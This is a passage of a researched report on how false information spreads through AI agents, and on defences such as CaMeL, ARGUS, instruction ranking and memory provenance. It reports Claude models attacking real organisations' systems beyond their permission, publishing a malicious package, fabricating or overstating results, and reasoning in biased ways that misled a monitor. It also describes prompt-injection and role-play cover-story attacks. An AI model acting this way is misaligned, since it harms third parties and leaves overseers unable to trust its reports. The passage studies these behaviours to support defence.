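Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and believes the role-play convinced Claude to take part. The published account contains no prompts or logs, so outsiders cannot establish whether Claude believed the cover story. It may have accepted the false employer and purpose as true. It may have carried out tasks that looked acceptable whoever was asking, in which case dividing the work mattered more than the cover story. Or it may have written down doubts and continued. The harmful actions fit all three explanations. Rerunning the same tasks without the cover story, and then with the cover story but without dividing the work, would help to distinguish them.

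Evidence against the story is equally hard to assess. Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which hardly fits a defensive test. But the work was split across many sessions and sub-agents, and the instance that sorted the data may never have received the claim about the operators' employer.

Claude also gave the operators false information. Anthropic found that it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them. Claude also kept written records of its findings, which the operators used to resume work after interruptions, so an invented result could have misled a later session. The account doesn't establish that this happened, or that the cover story had anything to do with the invented results.

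Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. A ban stops further use of Claude but doesn't recover stolen data, and Anthropic has evidence that the operators had passed lasting access to other teams.

### A false prompt that nobody meant to be false

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are a useful comparison because the people who gave the models false information believed it themselves. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

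The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The exercise was intended to be a simulation, but the models could reach the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks in order to measure the models' full abilities.

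In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted on the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew part of this explanation because Anthropic had relied on what Claude *said* it believed. The assessment attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

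It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that this model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but the software didn't let it. The model then attacked a third party's machine.

| Model | What it stated about its target | Anthropic's later interpretation | What remains unknown |
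|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company, but part of the exercise | Reckless, because it hardly questioned whether it had permission | Whether it would have stayed away if the prompt had listed the permitted systems |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Biased and reckless; the most worrying case | Whether the stated belief was genuine |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet; near the end, a real company | Biased, but with some concern about real effects | Whether it would usually have stopped |
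| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Serious, but less worrying than the others | Most of the causes, since Anthropic has examined it in less depth |

Saying that "the model had a false belief" is too vague for an investigation, as the case of Opus 4.7 shows. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company's systems were real but was mistaken about whether it had permission to attack them. It assumed that the company was a legitimate target because it could reach the systems from the exercise and the company's name matched the fictional one. When researchers reran parts of the task with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

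### Testing what Mythos 5 said it believed

The Mythos 5 incident is the best documented, because Anthropic published the log. The visible failure was that the model placed a malicious software package in a public registry and 15 outside systems installed it. The prompt had contained the false statement about internet access from the start. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881, decided on the package by about action 70 and published it at around action 1,400.

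The model met evidence throughout that it was not in a simulation. At action 81 it noted a sign of the real internet, and at action 82 it wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same passage it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When outside systems later installed the package, it explained them as part of the exercise. The registry removed the package within an hour, but by then the model had used leaked login details to enter a security company's database. Restoring the model's own state would not have undone the installations or the intrusion.

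To find out whether the evidence was too weak to recognise, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described 1 per cent of them that way. It had called 72 per cent part of the simulation and had not raised the question of whether the other 27 per cent were real.

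This comparison may overstate the bias. The researchers asked the separate copies directly whether the evidence was real, but didn't ask the original model. The copies also hadn't read the prompt. A model with good reason to trust its prompt should need stronger evidence to conclude that the prompt is wrong, so part of the gap may reflect reasonable trust.

Other tests are harder to explain that way. The researchers changed what the model had just read and let it continue from a point shortly before it committed to the plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. If a false belief were the only cause, the extra doubt should have made the model more cautious. Yet a plain statement that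 a particular machine was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's understanding of its situation seems to have affected its actions, but only when the text was unambiguous.

The model's own activity also seems to have kept it going. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between. Researchers also paused the run at different points and asked the model about real-world effects. The share of answers that acknowledged them peaked at about 88 per cent shortly after the model chose its plan, fell to about 15 per cent by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package.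 The share rose again to about 40 per cent after software had replaced earlier text with a summary for the second time. An investigator should therefore compare the model's statements before and after each summary instead of assuming that one statement shows what it believed throughout the run.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its answers, in 27 per cent of answers compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also looked for the model's view in its activations, using a tool that translates them into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output described something real. The tool can invent explanations, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state.

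The false account also misled a different model. In later tests, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that model's own reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### When a good outcome was partly luck

The internal research model seemed to behave best. It lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a copy, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism.

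When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped, so the evidence of a real target had some influence. When they added a statement that the target was real to the model's reasoning, it always stopped. A single log records one of many possible continuations, and an investigator who had read only the original would have thought this model much more reliable than it was.

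The lack of a way to end the task may also have contributed. When Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit before it attacked anyone. Being unable to stop may therefore have contributed more to the model's first error than its false belief about the target did.

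Outside observers interpret the incidents differently. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News, in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, that the model was fundamentally confused about what was happening. That fits Opus 4.6, which always described its target as part of the exercise when questioned. It fits Mythos 5 less well. In a separate test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in a failed attack. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in October that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm and went ahead, so an attack on a real target isn't enough to show that a model thought the target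 was simulated.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement always stopped the upload by its original route. The two tests involved different attacks and gave the model different information, so neither provides a general rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four earlier incidents with access to the logs and Anthropic's staff. Rerunning the complete tasks with an accurate prompt would be especially informative, because in July Anthropic said only that telling the models about their internet access might have changed what they did.

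## Stopping a falsehood from spreading

By the time an investigator traces a bad order back to the supplier's note, the company may already have spent the money. Its engineers have earlier chances to stop the error: when the note enters the agent's context, while the agent reasons about it, before the agent acts, when one agent reports to another, and when an agent saves something to memory.

### Marking where text came from

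The easiest defence is to tell the model which text came from outside. A developer can put special markers around each document, or add an instruction to treat documents as data. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *ARGUS*, using AgentLure, their benchmark of 320 attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. These agents have to rely on outside text because the user's request leaves out details such as the amount of a bill. The attacks imitate the text around them, so an attack placed in a bill looks like part of the bill.

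Attacks on an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 34.7 per cent with markers and 33.1 per cent with the instruction. Chance could explain these increases, but neither method showed any sign of helping. Repeating the user's request after every tool result lowered the rate to 18.8 per cent. However, the agent then completed only 75.0 per cent of its tasks when not under attack, down from 92.5 per cent, and used 14 times as many tokens.

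A model may infer a text's source from its style despite the label, as the experiments on role confusion showed. Even a label that the model respects doesn't show whether the text is true, and text with a trusted label may have been tampered with. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an attacker used invisible characters to add instructions to a legitimate security guide that users could install for Claude. The system treated the guide as trusted because the user had installed it, and someone who opened the file would not have seen the instructions.

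### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to prioritise instructions by the authority of their source, a ranking that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) calls the *instruction hierarchy*. The training uses invented conflicts, such as a web page that contradicts the system prompt, to teach the model to follow the higher-ranking source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the method to a 2024 study that trained GPT-3.5 on three levels of authority, and extends it to five. Such training can make a model refuse legitimate requests, a side effect that the five-level method is designed to reduce.

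A trained model can still fail in three ways, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). It may miss a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reason correctly but give an answer that breaks the rule.

Newer models resist standard attacks much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. Role training may account for some of this improvement, but the models differ in many other ways. A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. This may often have been the case for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had a rate of 2.1 per cent but completed only 27.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues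 also warn that adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

Ranking settles conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't apply to the supplier's note, which contains none. A model that follows its system prompt perfectly can still use the 90-day terms to calculate the due date.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Some designs prevent outside text from choosing the agent's actions, so they depend less on the model's judgement. The best known is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which uses two models. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text and returns values such as a date or a summary, but has no tools.

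Ordinary software then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it can check this record against rules that allow or refuse the call. A command hidden in a document can therefore alter a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where an orchestrator delegated work to specialised agents. Running CaMeL in every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because nearly all the attacks already failed against the other three models.

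On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the system and the tasks. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. If the first search shows that an extra step is needed, the program can't add one.

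Some requests do not fit CaMeL's design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted text, which the privileged model can't plan without reading that text. In a case reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a user asked an agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file named. This gave the file's author the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold.

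The rules on tool calls also help stop attacks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no such rules, so their 0.2 per cent figure may not extend to kinds of attack outside their benchmark.

### Why a false fact still gets through

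Suppose the cash-forecast agent runs on CaMeL. The privileged model writes a program that reads the supplier's file, extracts the payment terms, calculates the due date and runs the forecast. The program then sends an approval if the July balance covers the £30,000 order, and a refusal if it doesn't. The quarantined model reads the note and returns "90 days". With those terms, the forecast balance covers the order, so the program sends the approval.

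The note has changed a number without adding a step or changing the program, which uses that number to choose between the two endings that the privileged model wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and they don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. Chang and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice and the agent provides one as requested, but injected text gets it to report $50.

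CaMeL's records would show that "90 days" came from the supplier's file. A rule could stop the agent from updating the accounts with anything from such files, but it would also block genuine invoice amounts, which come from suppliers too. The company would need a narrower rule, such as accepting payment terms only from signed contracts. Such a rule works only for facts that someone has thought to protect, and only if the system can tell a signed contract from a forgery.

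Isolation can also make a false value harder to detect. In several runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program had no step to check for substitutions, so it continued with the wrong data. An ordinary orchestrator that read the reply might have detected the error.

### Labelling an error or removing it

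Once a falsehood is in the context, a developer can mark it as wrong or remove it. Marking it is often not enough. In the contextual drag study, most models did worse with a draft labelled wrong than with no draft, and their answers were more similar to that draft. A label helps more when it also gives the right answer, as Pakhomov and colleagues found with their note about a wrong value in a grid.

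Deleting a wrong draft would remove its effect on the model, but a system rarely knows which drafts are wrong. Deleting every draft would also discard the correct ones, which generally improve performance. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested two ways of cleaning a draft. In one, the model rewrote the draft before using it. In the other, the model first planned its own approach without the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful.

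The table shows average accuracy across the six open models in that test. The second column is the fairest comparison because those runs had no instruction to check the draft.

| Task | Problem alone | Wrong draft | Draft rewritten | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
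| Reasoning about code | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Both methods helped on every task, but neither restored performance on all three. Rewriting did poorly on the science questions, perhaps because a model that starts from a wrong draft keeps the draft's basic misconception. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. On the mathematics problems, filtering raised Nemotron-32B to 91.96 per cent, above its score without a draft, but left GPT-OSS-20B at 45.83 per cent, well below its 58.63 per cent without one. Both methods at least double the computation required.

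Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when given a wrong draft. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with a wrong draft, the model checks it, rejects it, and solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft. In the others, it approves the draft and reuses the answer.

With one wrong draft in the context, training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent without a draft. On three other sets of maths problems, the gains were only 2 to 7 percentage points, and the model still solved fewer than half as many problems as it did without a draft. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong.

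All of these methods depend on the model's own judgement of what is correct. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, which the model can solve again. It doesn't help with the supplier's note, because a plan the agent writes before reading the note can't include the true payment terms.

### Checking the evidence before an action

ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose, lets the agent read outside text but checks what each action relies on. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a line to the bill that requests a second payment to another account as a "service charge". A filter that only asks whether the task needs the payment tool will allow both payments. ARGUS checks them in four steps:

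1. It treats the system prompt and the user's request as trustworthy, and derives three limits on the task from the request.
2. It records everything the agent reads in a graph, linked to whatever led the agent to read it. A model divides each text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing trustworthy in the record supports.
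3. Before the agent does anything that changes the outside world, ARGUS traces each detail of the action, such as the amount or the recipient, to the passages behind it. If a detail relies on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
4. It checks the whole action against the limits from the first step. If the action fails either check, ARGUS blocks it and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

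The table compares ARGUS with three other defences on AgentLure. ToolFilter allows only the tools the request seems to need. MELON runs the agent again with the user's task hidden, to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. DRIFT derives an expected plan from the request and checks departures from it.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Token use |
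|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

ARGUS offers the best balance in this comparison. It appears to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly, but the estimate is rough. AgentLure has 40 underlying tasks, so the drop from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent probably represents two tasks. In attacked runs, ARGUS stopped nearly all the harmful actions, but the agent still completed the user's task only about a third of the time, slightly less often than with no defence.

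ARGUS depends most on its labels for individual passages. When Weng and colleagues made it treat each document as one benign passage, the attack success rate rose to 25.0 per cent, almost as high as with no defence. Removing any one of the other three checks raised it to between 7.5 and 11.2 per cent. The later checks therefore can't make up for the first model labelling a falsehood benign.

The supplier's note might receive that label. The user's request leads the agent to the supplier's file, the file contains the note, and a due date of 30 August follows from it. If the file also contains the signed contract, ARGUS could mark the note as anomalous because the two contradict each other. Without the contract, every check could pass. AgentLure includes attacks that use invented conditions or false evidence, and ARGUS held the success rate of each kind to 7.5 per cent or less, so it can catch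 more than commands. But it checks only actions that change something, so it could miss a false statement in a reply to the user.

Weng and colleagues also gave the people who wrote the attacks full details of ARGUS and the logs of their failed attempts. The rewritten attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time. Attacks through messages between agents improved most, from 2.5 to 15.0 per cent (from one to six of 40). Each rewritten attack had only one scored attempt, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed more often. All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the auditor, so they don't show how ARGUS would perform with a current model.

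### Giving the next agent the original source

When one agent reports to another, the receiving agent can mistake untrusted text for a user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected command, but CaMeL kept it from affecting the first two agents' plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

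This route accounted for every attack that succeeded when each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed it by splitting each message into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. No attack then succeeded in 949 trials on any of the five models, but the change lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. A false payment term would still pass through the data part, as it would with CaMeL itself.

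A false fact needs a different remedy, which is to show the receiver the evidence. In the chain experiment by Wang and Mannby, aggregators that saw only a fooled worker's report almost always repeated its error. When aggregators also saw the original source, they made no errors in 780 runs, although the attacker fooled the workers just as often.

A related test on 13 models had a similar result. Another agent claimed to be an expert and cited support for a false answer. When the models couldn't see the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the false answer on 179 of 180 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 112. When they could see it, neither switched on any question. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model tested, still gave in, on 90 questions.

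These results depend on the source being genuine. The attacker could argue with the models but couldn't change the source text. Strong models nearly always believed the forged correction notice when it had no warning signs, and a verifier that consulted the same files would probably make the same mistake. A useful check of the supplier's note has to use a source that whoever wrote the note could not have altered, such as a copy of the contract in another system or an employee at the supplier whose number the company already had.

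An agent checking a report also needs access to its source. Citing the supplier's file is little help if the agent can't open it, and some evidence, such as a paper contract, may not be available to any agent. Asking the sub-agent to quote its source takes less work than rereading the file, but a sub-agent fooled by a forged file may quote the forgery.

In a small test on a real agent system, Wang and Mannby found 15 failures in 40 runs without a defence. They found three failures when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, one when the instructions merely warned that the files might be unreliable, and none when the orchestrator read the record itself. With so few runs, the differences between the defences could be due to chance. The warning takes the least work to add, but an agent that distrusts its files may also reject genuine records. The test counted only attacked runs, so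 it doesn't show how often that happens in normal use.

Reading every source twice would cancel much of the saving from delegation. The company could limit the extra reading to facts that a payment or another important action depends on. In the cash forecast, the orchestrator would check the terms and amount of the £40,000 invoice, but not the supplier's phone number.

### Keeping a falsehood out of memory

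Memory needs its own controls. Chang and colleagues warn that text from an untrusted source can be retrieved from memory as trusted guidance, even if a design like CaMeL restricted the original document. The system can prevent this by storing each entry's provenance with it. "Payment terms: 90 days" would become "Payment terms: 90 days, according to an unsigned note in the supplier's file, read on 3 June". A later agent could then treat the entry as cautiously as the original note, or a rule on tool calls could apply the same restrictions to it.

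Reviewing a false entry before the agent saves it can keep it out of memory, provided the reviewer sees what the agent is about to save and where it came from. A user's general approval isn't enough. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues describe, a document about Albert Einstein caused the assistant to write a normal summary and ask whether it was helpful. Answering either yes or no caused the assistant to save a malicious instruction. The memory managers in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues also lacked information, since they never received the altered document.

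An expiry date limits how long a falsehood can do harm. Its benefit can be compared with that of review by using the hypothetical system described earlier, which saves a falsehood 80 per cent of the time and then uses it in 57 per cent of close tasks. Over three such tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 74 per cent. If the entry expires after the first task, the chance falls to the 46 per cent calculated earlier for a single task. If the entry never expires but a reviewer rejects half of the falsehoods that the system would have saved, the chance over three tasks is

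0.40 × (1 − 0.43³) = 0.368,

or about 37 per cent. Review does better here because it acts before the first use. Expiry also deletes true entries, which the agent then has to look up again, while review costs someone's time with every entry.

Expiry dates don't stop a falsehood if the agent keeps copying it into new entries with later dates. Yang and colleagues found that a planted instruction often reappeared in entries the agent later wrote or rewrote. A derived entry should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

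Deleting a falsehood raises the same problem. Someone who removes the entry about 90-day terms also has to find the entries that depend on it, such as a note that the July balance can cover a £30,000 order. To make this possible, the system has to record which entries were in the agent's context each time the agent wrote a new one. It can then follow these links and delete or recalculate whatever relied on the falsehood. It should keep an entry if other evidence is enough to support it. ARGUS applies the same test to actions.

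Such links tend to include too much. The graph in ARGUS connects every text in the agent's input to its next action, and a further check has to determine which texts influenced the action. A memory system that skipped that check might delete a hundred accurate entries because the false one was in the context when the agent wrote them. The links may also miss copies outside the memory system, such as a date in the accounts. Deleting entries or restoring a saved state also cannot recall an email that the agent has sent.

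### Recording why an agent changed its mind

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version of provenance. The system would record each claim an agent relies on, with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would compare the size of each proposed change to a claim with the evidence, and reject large changes that have little support. Agreement among agents would count for less when their sources weren't independent. That could help in cases like the rumour experiment by Hu and colleagues, where all five analysts had read the same feed.

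The proposal remains untested as a defence against cascades. Li and colleagues ran simulations in which the firewall limited the spread of false beliefs, but they assumed the rules for how those beliefs spread, so the simulations illustrate the idea without showing that real agents behave that way. They also built a small prototype and tested it in two ways, neither of which followed a false belief from one agent to another. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images, the prototype reduced unsafe replies from 67.92 to 8.19 per cent and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. On 400 attacks against agents, it reduced how often they selected an attacker's tool from 6.5 per cent to zero.

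The record would also be only as reliable as its scores. If a model rated the supplier's note highly reliable because of its convincing signature, the firewall would let the 90-day terms through, and the record would show strong evidence for them.

The table matches each stage of a cascade to these defences.

| Stage | Defence | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting: false text enters the context | Source markers | No benefit on AgentLure | A label doesn't show whether text is true |
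| Planting: outside text issues a command | Training to rank instructions by role | Newer models resist standard attacks, though the cause is unclear | A false fact contains no instruction to rank |
| Adoption: outside text changes the plan | Isolation, as in CaMeL | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | False values can still select the wrong branch |
| Adoption: a wrong draft affects reasoning | Filtering drafts; training to start afresh | Partial recovery on mathematics, science and code | The model has to recognise the error itself |
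| Propagation or failure: the agent acts | Checking each action's evidence, as in ARGUS | Attack success fell from 28.8% to 3.8% on one older model | False evidence that looks legitimate; attacked tasks often remain unfinished |
| Propagation: one agent reports to another | Giving the receiver the original source | No errors in 780 simulated runs | Forged or unavailable sources |
| Propagation: the agent saves to memory | Provenance, review, expiry and linked deletion | Attacks show where each is needed; the benefits above are calculated, not measured | Copies outside the memory system |
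| Propagation: beliefs spread through a group | Auditable belief updates | Simulations and a small prototype | Untested on real cascades |
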